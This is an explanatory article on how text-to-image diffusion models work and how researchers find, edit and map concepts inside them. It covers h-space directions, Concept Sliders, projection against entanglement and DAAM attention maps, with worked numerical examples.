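# Finding, testing and explaining the concepts inside text-to-image diffusion models

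## How text-to-image diffusion models work and what counts as a concept inside one

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, using the prompt to guide each one. Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image all work this way. These models are trained on very large collections of captioned images. Nobody programs in what a hat or a watercolour looks like, so whatever a trained model contains about hats is in its weights and in the numbers it computes while it runs.

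Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, search those numbers for patterns that match concepts. A concept here is anything a person can name or recognise in images, such as an object, an attribute, a style or a layout. Someone who finds the right pattern can sometimes strengthen the concept in the picture or remove it. It is easy to give a pattern a plausible but wrong name, so much of the work is checking that the name fits.

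### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion takes a text prompt, such as "A cinematic shot of a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at a BBQ party" (from *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024). A text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. There are usually 77 token positions with 768 or 1,024 numbers each (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026). The encoder comes from CLIP, a separate model that learned to match images with captions, and its weights stay fixed while the image network trains. Newer systems use other encoders. *DiTailed* (2026) lists CLIP together with the language model T5 for Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, and a vision-language model for Qwen-Image.

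The model starts from noise on a grid much smaller than the finished picture. Working directly on pixels takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that training the strongest pixel-based models took 150 to 1,000 GPU days. To reduce this, Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image and the other restores it, and then ran the diffusion process on the compressed version. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, which reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The compressed grid is called the latent image, and *Generative Models* (2026) reports that nearly all large image generators now work on one.

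To train the denoising network, engineers take a real image, compress it to a latent z₀, draw random noise ε and mix the two:

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

The subscript t indicates the noise level, and α and σ set the proportions of clean latent and noise. The network takes the noisy latent, t and the text vectors as input, and learns to predict the noise by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the true ε. Subtracting σ_t times the predicted noise from z_t and dividing by α_t then gives an estimate of the clean latent.

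Generation runs this in reverse. It starts from a grid of pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the grid, a sampling rule removes part of the predicted noise, and the slightly cleaner result goes into the next step. One reason for going in steps is that the prompt leaves nearly everything open, including the sloth's pose, the lighting and where the barbecue stands. As Buchanan and colleagues point out, a network that had to give one best answer would output the average of all the pictures that fit the prompt, which is a blur. The steps let the process settle on one of these pictures. The choice depends on the starting noise, so the same prompt with a different random seed gives a different sloth. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) commonly runs for 20 steps or more, while SDXL Turbo, a version distilled for speed, needs one to four.

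The words reach the image through cross-attention. At many layers of the denoising network, each image position produces a query vector, and each token supplies a key vector and a value vector. The network takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of the vectors' length d, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The position then receives the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form, with all queries, keys and values stacked in Q, K and V, the operation is

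softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose a position on what is becoming the sloth's face has scores of 2 for "sloth", 1 for "tuxedo" and 0 for "party", ignoring the other tokens. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so this position takes most of its text information from "sloth". Other positions can have quite different weights, which is how "tuxedo" affects the chest and "party" the background.

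Most systems then exaggerate the prompt's influence by a method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blank out the prompt at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. During generation the network runs twice per step, and the sampler uses

(1 + w) × (prediction with prompt) − w × (prediction without prompt)

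If the model predicts 0.5 for some number with the prompt and 0.3 without it, and w is 6, the result is 1.7, which is 0.3 plus seven times the difference of 0.2. Higher values of w produce better individual images but less variety among them. Software usually shows users the guidance scale 1 + w. *Diffusion Explainer*, a public teaching tool by Lee, Hoover and colleagues (2023), has a slider for this scale with the values 0, 1, 7 and 20. At 0 the prompt has no effect, and at 1 its effect is not exaggerated.

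After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent grid into pixels in a single pass. The decoder limits how much fine detail the picture can have, but the sloth, its suit and the party are already in the latent, so researchers look for concepts mostly in the denoising network.

The denoising network is either a U-net or a diffusion transformer. A U-net shrinks the image representation in stages to a small bottleneck and then expands it again, with skip connections that carry fine detail across. The text enters by cross-attention at several of the stages. A diffusion transformer lacks the bottleneck, which had been a natural place to look for concepts. In the version that *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced for Stable Diffusion 3, the latent grid becomes a sequence of tokens, one for each two-by-two patch of positions. The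 text tokens join this sequence, and every token can attend to all the others in each block. Image and text tokens pass through separate weights and interact only through attention. Because the text tokens change from block to block, a concept may be represented in them as well as in the image tokens. In the paper's comparison, this design outperformed a transformer with cross-attention, a plain transformer and a hybrid of U-net and transformer. According to *TIDE* (2026), most current state-of-the-art models use it. Many of the newer models also predict the straight path from noise to image instead of the noise, but they still generate images step by step.

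### Activations, neurons and directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer, one image position and one denoising step. In the layers of SDXL Turbo that Surkov and colleagues studied, the image representation is a map of 16 by 16 positions with 1,280 numbers at each, so one block of layers produces 1,024 activations over a four-step generation. They recorded what each block adds to the representation, while other researchers record the running total. Both count as activations, but a vector found in one may not have a sensible effect in the other, so anyone repeating an experiment has to know which was recorded.

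Looking for a concept in a single neuron (one entry in such a list) often fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Suppose that, in a model with two neurons, a hat at full strength produces the activation (0.8, 0.6) and snow produces (0.6, −0.8). The first neuron responds to both. If its activation is 0.6, the picture may contain snow, or a hat at three quarters of full strength, and we can't tell which from this neuron alone. Using both neurons, we can separate the two concepts completely, because multiplying the snow activation entry by entry with (0.8, 0.6) and adding the results gives zero. Each concept lies along a direction at an angle to the neurons' axes, which are set by the architecture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this mismatch between axes and learned directions as the reason that single neurons seem to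 mix concepts.

A third concept makes things harder, since only two directions in a plane can be at right angles. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more properties than they have neurons by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A space with 1,280 dimensions has room for very many such directions. They interfere a little with one another, but this does limited harm as long as only a few of the properties are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed the effect in small artificial networks and found that polysemantic neurons form there as they do in real ones. The paper describes superposition itself as likely to carry over to real networks, but is much less certain that the particular geometry will. Random starting weights are another possible cause of polysemantic neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a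 mathematical result that these weights can leave some neurons polysemantic even when there are more neurons than properties to represent. Polysemantic neurons are therefore a good reason to stop looking at neurons one at a time, but rather weak evidence about why the network is built that way.

Researchers look instead for a direction, which is a vector v with as many entries as the activation. Adding v to activations should strengthen one concept in the image, and the dot product of v with an activation measures how much of the concept is already there. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. A feature is one of the dictionary's vectors, together with how strongly it is active at each position, so every feature has a direction. The superposition literature uses "feature" more loosely, for any property that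 a network represents, and the two senses are easy to confuse.

All of this assumes that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. If they do, "hat" shifts the activations along much the same vector whether the wearer is a sloth or a bride, and more of the concept shifts them further. Nothing in the training of a diffusion model requires this, but the assumption is reasonable because the layers of a network work largely through weighted sums, which can measure how far activations lie along a direction. Adding well-chosen vectors also often changes pictures in the expected way. However, a concept such as a pose could trace a curve, or "hat" could have one direction in the layers that arrange the scene and an unrelated one in the layers that add texture. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) goes further and describes networks by regions of activation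 space. A method that can only return directions will return some whether or not the concept has one, so its output alone cannot confirm the assumption.

### Changing an activation

The basic intervention is an addition. If h is an activation, v a direction and a a number that sets the strength, the new activation is

h′ = h + a v

Let h = (2, −1, 0.5) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), a vector of length one. With a = 3, the new activation h′ = h + av is (3.8, −1, 2.9). Its dot product with v rises from 1.6 to 4.6, and the middle number stays the same because v has a zero there. Setting a = −1.6 gives (1.04, −1, −0.78), whose dot product with v is zero. This removes the component of h along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The network then continues from h′ instead of h, and the researcher compares the finished picture with one made without the change from the same prompt and starting noise.

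In an image model, the strength of the added vector can vary across the image. Surkov and colleagues let the user paint a mask and add the vector only inside it. They used this to put tiger texture on a pirate's face. They can also scale the vector at each position by how active the feature already is there, which strengthens or weakens the concept where it already appears.

Guidance complicates this because the network now runs twice per step, and the researcher has to choose which run to change. When Surkov and colleagues added the tiger vector in both runs, no tiger texture appeared, even at double the strength. The texture appeared when they changed only the run with the prompt, and the best result came from adding the vector in that run and subtracting it in the other. The guidance formula roughly accounts for this, because its subtraction cancels most of the effect when the vector moves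 both noise predictions by the same amount. Assuming the network's response is proportional to the size of the change, which is only approximately true, changing the prompted run alone with w at 6 has about seven times the effect of changing both runs the same way. Adding in one run and subtracting in the other has about thirteen times the effect. When an intervention seems to do nothing, the cause may therefore be the set-up rather than the concept.

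Reports of such experiments often use two automatic scores. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that CLIP produces for two images, or for an image and a text. A higher value means a closer match in content. LPIPS compares two images' activations across the layers of a pretrained vision network, and a lower value means that the images look more alike. Buchanan and colleagues note that it tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel-by-pixel comparison does. The scores are most useful together, because a good edit raises the picture's CLIP similarity to the new description while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original small. The CLIP score calls for some caution because Stable Diffusion's text encoder also comes from CLIP, so a weakness in CLIP can affect both the picture and its score.

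### Three claims that need separate evidence

Suppose that a feature is active on the sloth's suit and somebody labels it "tuxedo". Three different claims can hide behind that label.

The weakest claim is that the concept can be read from the activations, for example that they reveal whether and where there is a tuxedo. A feature that activates in the right place supports this. But the word "tuxedo" was in the prompt, and cross-attention feeds the prompt into the image positions at many layers, so we would expect some activations there to correlate with tuxedos. Being able to read the concept shows that the information is present, but not whether anything later in the network depends on it.

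The claim that the model uses a feature to make the image is causal, so it needs support from an intervention. A feature can be easy to interpret and still have little effect on the picture when changed. Surkov and colleagues examined the nine features most active on the sloth prompt in the middle block of SDXL Turbo's U-net. Most were easy to interpret, including one active on chests, one on necks and neck accessories, and one on people in the background, but changing them had very subtle effects on the picture. Nine features on one prompt is a small sample, though they also found little causal impact for this block in a larger editing benchmark. A weak effect does not prove that the model doesn't use a feature, because other layers may supply the same information, or the feature may need others to be active beside it, as they suspect for a later block. A strong effect from pushing an activation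 far along a vector shows that the vector can alter the picture, but not that the model relies on it when left alone.

The last claim is that the feature stands for tuxedos and little else. One feature from the sloth picture was active on the suit, and a person who saw only that picture could fairly have called it "tuxedo", but the other images that activated it most strongly showed costumed characters in festive scenes. Subtracting such a feature might well spoil the tuxedo, so a successful intervention would not have shown that the name was wrong. Testing the name requires looking at many images that activate the feature to see how consistently they show the same concept, which is the feature's specificity. Sensitivity, how often the feature is active when its concept is present, needs a separate check on images chosen because they contain the concept, since a feature that is active only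 on tuxedos can still miss half of them.

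## Finding a direction for a concept

The way to find a direction depends on what we start with. If we have pictures that show the concept and pictures that lack it, we can compare the model's activations for the two sets. If we only have a name for the concept, we can use a pair of prompts instead, such as "smiling face" and "face". If we have neither, we can search the model for directions that change its pictures a lot, but we then have to work out what each direction does by looking at the results.

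Most of these methods date from 2022 and 2023. Researchers developed many of them on U-nets that generate one kind of picture, such as faces or churches, without a text prompt, so the results may not hold for text-to-image models.

### h-space and the asymmetric edit

The usual place to look in a U-net is the bottleneck. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, named the space of activations there h-space and proposed a way to edit pictures through it while leaving the model's weights alone. They used a deterministic sampler called DDIM. It can also run backwards, from a photograph to the noise that would have produced it, so the method works on real photographs too. Each step estimates the clean picture and then puts back a slightly smaller amount of noise:

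x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} P_t + σ_{t−1} ε_t

Here ε_t is the predicted noise, x_t is the noisy picture, and P_t = (x_t − σ_t ε_t) / α_t is the estimate of the clean picture. The notation uses x_t instead of z_t because these models work directly on pixels.

The predicted noise enters this formula twice, with opposite signs. Suppose α_t is 0.6, σ_t is 0.8, α_{t−1} is 0.61 and σ_{t−1} is 0.792. An edit that shifts the predicted noise by Δε then changes the first term by −0.813 Δε and the second by 0.792 Δε, which leaves only about 2% of the shift. Kwon and colleagues concluded that such edits cancel themselves out, so they changed the activations only for the first term:

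x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} P_t(h_t + Δh_t) + σ_{t−1} ε_t(h_t)

This method is called the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. It runs the network twice at each step, once with the change Δh_t and once without.

An ordinary denoising step also changes the picture only a little, and small changes add up over many steps, which weakens the cancellation argument. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) put the change into both terms, which takes one run of the network per step. After adjusting the strength, they got pictures very similar to those from the asymmetric method. The asymmetry amplifies an edit, but someone with limited compute can probably do without it.

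To find Δh for an attribute, Kwon and colleagues trained a small network that takes the bottleneck activation and the denoising step and returns the change to add. Its training objective uses CLIP. If ΔT is the difference between CLIP's vectors for "smiling face" and "face", and ΔI is the difference between its vectors for the edited and original pictures, the main part of the loss is

1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)

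This term is zero when the picture has moved in the same direction as the text. Another term penalises differences between the two pictures, to preserve the rest of the face. Training used 1,000 pictures and took about 20 minutes per attribute on three RTX 3090 graphics cards.

The full edit has three stages. The first applies the change during the early steps, which determine the picture's content. The second is ordinary denoising. In the third, near the end, the sampler adds some random noise back to improve quality. Kwon and colleagues end the first stage at the step where the LPIPS distance between the original picture and P_t has fallen to 0.33, and they extend it for attributes that need a larger visual change.

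They claimed that h-space has several properties. The same Δh has the same effect on different pictures. Scaling it scales the effect, and a negative scale reverses it, even though the training never used one. Adding two changes produces both effects, and the change for an attribute is roughly the same at every step. Together, these properties would mean that an attribute such as smiling has a direction in the sense used here. Most of the evidence is pictures. In the most informative comparison, they replaced the small network's output with its average over 20 pictures, and then with a single vector averaged over the steps as well. The resulting edits look almost identical. By contrast, a change to the predicted noise that was optimised for one picture distorted other pictures.

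H-space is robust to changes only up to a point. Kwon and colleagues added random vectors three times as large as the change for smiling and still got realistic pictures. Haas and colleagues saw pictures degrade rapidly when they increased the scale of random directions. The two groups used different models and scales, so they may both be right.

Kwon and colleagues also asked 80 people to compare Asyrp's edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole model for each attribute. They preferred Asyrp overall in 94.9% of comparisons for ordinary face attributes, 76.8% for churches and 63.1% for targets outside the training data, such as a Pixar character. This is good evidence that Asyrp's edits look better than DiffusionCLIP's, but it doesn't test the claimed properties of the space.

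The paper listed two limits that later work took up: Asyrp rarely changed a picture's overall style, and its use in latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion was an open question. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses h-space in a latent diffusion model to guide pictures towards an artist's style, and reports that clusters for different artists stay separate at all the noise levels it plots. This separation shows only that style can be read from h-space. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still builds on the three-stage edit. *RemEdit* (2026) accepts that simple offsets give reliable edits but disputes the common explanation that linearity is the reason. Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, so researchers using them have to choose another layer and check the properties again.

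### Starting from labelled images

With labelled images, the calculation is a difference of averages. Haas and colleagues take n pictures with the attribute and n without, record the bottleneck activations at every step, and compute

v = (1/n) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

where h_i⁺ comes from a picture with the attribute and h_i⁻ from one without. They used a face model and had a classifier score its pictures on 40 attributes, such as glasses and smiling. The highest-scoring pictures became the positive examples and the lowest-scoring ones the negative examples. Nothing needs training, so the cost is that of generating and labelling the pictures.

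Haas and colleagues needed only a few labelled examples to find a smile direction in h-space, but more than 200 when they ran the same calculation on the starting noise. They also ran real photographs of 100 people with posed expressions backwards through the model and obtained directions for expressions such as happiness and surprise. They judged these directions by looking at edited faces.

The weakness of this method is that the direction includes every average difference between the two groups. If the people with glasses in the sample are older, the glasses direction will also include age. Matching the groups on age would help, but researchers can only match the attributes they think of.

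### Starting from the model alone

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Haas and colleagues generated many random faces and stored the bottleneck activations. For each step, they then computed the principal components, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C:

C = (1/n) Σ (h_i − h̄)(h_i − h̄)ᵀ,  C v_j = λ_j v_j

Here h̄ is the average activation and λ_j is the variance along v_j. The j-th editing direction consists of the j-th component from every step. The method requires n complete generations and one such analysis per step, but no training. Haas and colleagues used an incremental version of the algorithm because the stored activations would not fit in memory.

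Several of the leading components changed pose, gender, age or smile, while random directions of the same length barely changed the picture. But a large variance doesn't make a direction meaningful to a person, and small local changes, such as closing the eyes, did not appear among the components. Before using components joined across steps, it is worth checking that neighbouring steps agree, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and two components with similar variance can swap places from one step to the next.

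To find local changes, Haas and colleagues looked instead at how strongly the network's output reacts to the bottleneck. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to h. Its singular value decomposition is

J = U Σ Vᵀ

and the columns of V with the largest singular values are the small changes to h that alter the predicted noise most. In their face model, h has 32,768 entries and the output has 196,608, so J would have about 6.4 billion entries and take up some 26 gigabytes for a single step at ordinary precision.

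Power iteration finds the direction that JᵀJ stretches most, without storing the matrix. We start with a random vector, multiply it by JᵀJ, rescale it and repeat. If JᵀJ stretches one axis by 9 and the other by 1, the vector (1, 1) becomes (9, 1) and then (81, 1), ignoring the rescaling, which points almost entirely along the first axis. Each round needs one derivative computed forwards through the network and one computed backwards. The resulting direction is specific to one image and one denoising step, so finding three directions at each of 50 steps would give 150 candidate edits to review. A mask over the eyes or mouth restricts the search to changes in that region.

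These searches found directions that opened the mouth, closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows, and in the examples the directions had similar effects on other faces. This method and principal components gave less interpretable results on models trained on churches and bedrooms. The faces were aligned, with the eyes and mouth in about the same place in every picture, which probably makes the search much easier. A text-to-image model produces far more varied pictures than any of these models.

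Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, edit the noisy image itself and use h-space only to measure distance. They take the Jacobian J of the bottleneck activation with respect to the noisy image x, and define the length of a small change v to the image as

‖v‖² = vᵀ Jᵀ J v

This is called a pullback metric because it pulls the ordinary distance in h-space back to the space of noisy images. If J multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same ordinary length, but their pullback lengths are 3 and 1. The method selects the unit vectors with the greatest pullback length, which are again singular vectors of a Jacobian. To make the computation practical, Park and colleagues first sum the bottleneck activation over its positions, which discards information about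 where things are in the picture.

Such a direction is valid only near the image where the search found it. For a stronger edit, the method takes a small step, recomputes the Jacobian at the new image, projects the old direction onto the new set of leading directions and takes another step. This procedure, known as geodesic shooting, requires a lot of computation at every step. Park and colleagues also looked for directions that apply to all images by comparing 100 samples and averaging the directions that matched best. At the noisiest denoising step, the leading directions of different images overlapped much more than random ones would. At later denoising steps, many directions had similar importance, and averaging them was hard to justify.

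They also found that early edits change coarse attributes and late edits change fine detail. Their examples include Stable Diffusion, so the method is more relevant to text-to-image work than one tested only on faces. They named the attributes by looking at selected pictures. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) developed the same idea into a basis of editing directions around each image. *GeoNaviDiff* and *RemEdit* continue this geometric approach.

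Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, instead train a set of K directions that are easy to tell apart. Each training round picks a direction k and a strength s at random and generates two pictures from the same noise, one with the shift and one without. A second network, the reconstructor, receives both pictures and has to recover k and s. The loss for the directions and the reconstructor is

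0.1 × (classification error for k) + 0.1 × |ŝ − s| + L_G

where ŝ is the reconstructor's estimate of the strength. The term L_G comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish shifted pictures from unshifted ones, and the directions have to make this difficult. Without it, training on handwritten digits found a shortcut and turned every digit into a fixed meaningless pattern, which the reconstructor could recognise easily.

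This takes more compute than the other unsupervised searches, because the gradients have to pass back through a whole generation of 20 to 40 steps. Zhang and colleagues saved memory by running the generation twice and keeping the detailed record for only one step at a time. They still used eight RTX 3090 cards and 3,000 to 15,000 training rounds per model.

They also evaluated all of their directions, not just the attractive ones. For faces, they trained 256 directions, and the reconstructor identified the right one in 93% of cases, compared with 0.4% for guessing. Then 16 people with a background in computer vision scored the directions, with two people scoring each one. A direction scored 1 only if the change was smooth, consistent over eight examples and easy to interpret. The average score for faces was 0.28. For digits, with 32 directions, the reconstructor was less accurate (77%), but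 the average score was higher (0.52).

The standard for a mark of 1 was strict, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately trained more directions than the number of concepts they expected to find. Even so, directions that a network can tell apart almost perfectly may mostly produce changes that people can't name. A page of good examples from such a method gives little idea of how many failures a user will have to sort through.

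### Starting from prompts or example images

In text-to-image models, the prompt can serve as a label. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, generate pictures with a prompt that contains the concept, such as "a female face", and then remove the concept from the prompt. They optimise a vector in h-space so that the model can still predict the noise in those pictures from the shorter prompt, which requires the vector to supply the missing concept. They apply the results to fairer and safer image generation. NoiseCLR, by Dalva and Yanardag (2023), needs no name for the concept and starts from a small set of unlabelled pictures of one domain, such as faces or cats. It learns several directions at once, using a training objective that favours directions whose effect on the predicted noise is similar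 across pictures but different from that of the other directions.

Concept Sliders, which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, introduced, change the model's weights instead of its activations. A slider is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which adds a small correction to a weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + s B A

B and A are matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. For a 1,280 by 1,280 weight matrix and a rank of 4, the slider has 10,240 trainable numbers instead of 1.6 million. The user sets s when generating a picture, and a negative value reverses the effect.

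To train an age slider, we choose a target prompt c such as "person", a prompt c₊ for more of the attribute ("old person") and a prompt c₋ for less of it ("young person"). The original model, with its weights fixed, supplies the noise prediction that the model with the slider should make:

ε*(x, c, t) = ε(x, c, t) + η (ε(x, c₊, t) − ε(x, c₋, t))

If the original model predicts 0.5 for "person", 0.6 for "old person" and 0.3 for "young person", and η is 1, the slider has to move the prediction for "person" to 0.8. Training minimises the squared difference between the slider's prediction and this value. The formula resembles the one for classifier-free guidance, but the slider stores the result in weights, so generating a picture doesn't require running the model on the two additional prompts.

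A slider can learn a concept that is hard to describe from pairs of "before" and "after" pictures. It learns to predict the noise in the "before" picture at negative strength and the noise in the "after" picture at positive strength. Gandikota and colleagues made an eye-size slider from pairs an artist supplied. The slider increased eye size almost as much as the training pairs did, according to an automatic measurement of the eye region.

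"Concept Sliders" compared its text-based sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which changes the prompt and reuses the original cross-attention. The age slider raised the CLIP score for the edited description by 3.93, against 1.10 for Prompt-to-Prompt. It also changed the picture less, with an LPIPS distance of 0.06 against 0.15. For "rusty", the two methods had about equal CLIP scores, and the slider changed the picture much less. Part of the low LPIPS comes from switching the slider on only after the early steps have fixed the layout, which also weakens the edit. Human raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, and in 22% when a "fix hands" slider was on.

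These tests are stronger than a page of examples, but they only measure how useful the edit is. Training creates the slider, so its success doesn't show that the original model had a matching direction in its activations. A slider trained on prompts at least gets its targets from the model's own predictions, but one trained on picture pairs can add information that the model lacked.

Sliders have become a common baseline. *CASL* (2026), which finds concepts with sparse autoencoders, trained sliders for comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 1,000 iterations at rank 4. *FreeSliders* (2025) needs no training and extends sliders to audio and video. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains an adapter on a very small set of pictures with the lights on and off, runs it at positive and negative strength, and extracts a direction that turns the lights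 on or off depending on its sign.

### Entanglement and projection

The main failure of all these methods is entanglement, in which an edit for one attribute also changes another. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation carries age and the second carries glasses, and our search has returned (0.8, 0.6) as the age direction. Moving along it makes people older and also gives them glasses. If we know that the glasses direction is (0, 1), we can subtract the part of the age direction that lies along it. For directions v₁ and v₂, the formula is

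v = v₁ − (v₁ · v₂ / ‖v₂‖²) v₂

The dot product here is 0.6, so we subtract 0.6 times (0, 1) and get (0.8, 0), which changes only age. To remove several directions at once, Haas and colleagues put them in the columns of a matrix V and compute [I − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ] v₁, where I is the identity matrix. The formula also works when the unwanted directions are not at right angles to one another.

They tested projection on five attributes, with ten runs of 100 generated faces each, and used CLIP to score how much each edit changed each attribute. The table gives the results for two of the edits.

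| Edit in Haas and colleagues | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, original direction | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Age, after projection | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Glasses, original direction | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Glasses, after projection | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Before projection, the glasses direction changed age and gender about twice as much as it changed glasses. After projection, each of the five edits changed its intended attribute the most. But the age edit's effect on glasses fell only from 0.40 to 0.38, and the glasses edit's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, almost as large as its effect on glasses.

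One reason projection can fail is that it makes vectors perpendicular only in h-space. The picture also depends on the network's later layers, which are not linear, so two perpendicular changes can still affect the same part of a face.

Projection also relies on the unwanted direction being right. In the example, removing the supposed age direction (0.8, 0.6) from the glasses direction (0, 1) leaves (−0.48, 0.64), which adds glasses but makes people younger, because the supposed age direction was itself contaminated. If two directions are nearly parallel, little is left after the subtraction, and raising the strength to compensate also magnifies any errors. And if the model has learned that older people usually wear glasses, its later layers may add them to any face that looks old enough.

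Some of the remaining entanglement could also come from the measurement. If CLIP associates glasses with age, it may give an older face a higher score for glasses even when the person wears none. Counting glasses by eye in a sample of the edited pictures would quickly settle this.

Gandikota and colleagues deal with entanglement during training. To keep an age slider from changing race, they name the same race in both the "old" and the "young" prompt, repeat this for several races and add up the differences, so that race largely cancels out. Across 2,500 pictures, the age edit also changed race or gender in 36% of cases without these extra prompts and in 10% with them. The low-rank constraint also helped, since the figure was 19% without it. They still had to choose by hand which attributes to protect. This interference score covers only race and gender, so an age slider that added glasses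 to every face could still get a perfect score.

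## Mapping where a concept appears in an image

Researchers can use cross-attention to quickly find which part of a picture the word "tuxedo" affected. The cross-attention weights for "tuxedo" across all image positions form a small map. Researchers combine many such maps into one heat map and lay it over the finished picture. This needs no training or labelled images, but the user has to name the concept first.

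### Adding up the attention weights

The best-known method is DAAM, short for diffusion attentive attribution maps, which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, developed for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of weights side by side. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 such heads in total, so a generation with 30 steps produces 3,840 small maps for each token. Their sizes differ because a U-net works at several resolutions. DAAM enlarges them all to the size of the picture, using smooth interpolation, and adds them up:

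D_k(x, y) = Σ F̃_k(x, y)

DAAM computes D_k by summing the enlarged maps F̃_k for word k over all heads, layers and denoising steps. To get a yes-or-no map, it marks the positions where D_k is at least τ times its maximum, with τ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the prompt has only two words, "sloth" and "party", and the picture has four positions. There is one denoising step and two heads, whose maps are already the right size. At each position, each head's weights for the two words add up to one, so the two words' totals across both heads add up to two.

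| Position | "sloth", head A | "sloth", head B | "sloth", total | "party", total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Top right | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Bottom left | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Bottom right | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

With τ at 0.4, the cut-off for both words is 0.64. The map for "sloth" covers the top two positions, and the map for "party" covers everything except the top left, so the two maps overlap at the top right. Raising τ to 0.6 moves the cut-off to 0.96 and removes the overlap.

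Because the cut-off is a fraction of the word's own maximum, a yes-or-no map always marks something, even if the object never appeared. The unthresholded map is more informative when the object is missing. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports that when FLUX failed to draw the building blocks in a playroom prompt, the map for those words was very diffuse.

Adding up the steps also hides how a map develops. *D-Fusion* (2025) describes maps that locate objects poorly in the early steps, mark them precisely in the middle steps, and shift to details such as a cat's face near the end. Tang and colleagues found that all steps and layers improved the match with the object's outline, so the full sum makes sense for finding that outline. Keeping the steps separate, as the tool in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) does, is better for finding when the layout was settled.

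### How well the maps match objects

The usual test compares a map with an outline of the object. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. If the sloth in the example occupies only the top left, the map for "sloth" scores 1/2.

Tang and colleagues generated 200 pictures, half from ordinary captions and half from captions with the nouns swapped, and had annotators outline the objects. With τ at 0.4, DAAM's mean IoU over all nouns was 60.7% on the ordinary captions and 58.3% on the swapped ones. Marking the whole picture would have scored about 20%, and CLIPSeg, a model trained on outlined objects, scored about 71%. DAAM did well for a method that was not trained to find objects.

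Outlines work only for nouns, so crowd workers also rated how well the maps reflected 2,800 words of all kinds. They rated maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good" on a five-point scale, and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". The raters judged whether a map was plausible, which is a weak test because, as the paper acknowledges, a map for "quickly" might explain "running" just as well.

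The maps for descriptive adjectives extend far beyond the objects they describe. For a prompt asking for a rusty shovel in a clean shed, the map for "rusty" covered much of the picture. Tang and colleagues then held the cross-attention maps fixed, to preserve the layout, and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden". The shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel, so the adjective affected the background too, as the wide map had suggested.

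Overlap between two nouns' maps is harder to interpret. In 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra", the model drew both objects in 72% to 78% of cases when the maps overlapped little and in 10% to 36% when they overlapped a lot. The overlap may cause the model to merge the two objects. It may also be a result of the failure, because when the picture contains only one object, both words' maps may fall on it.

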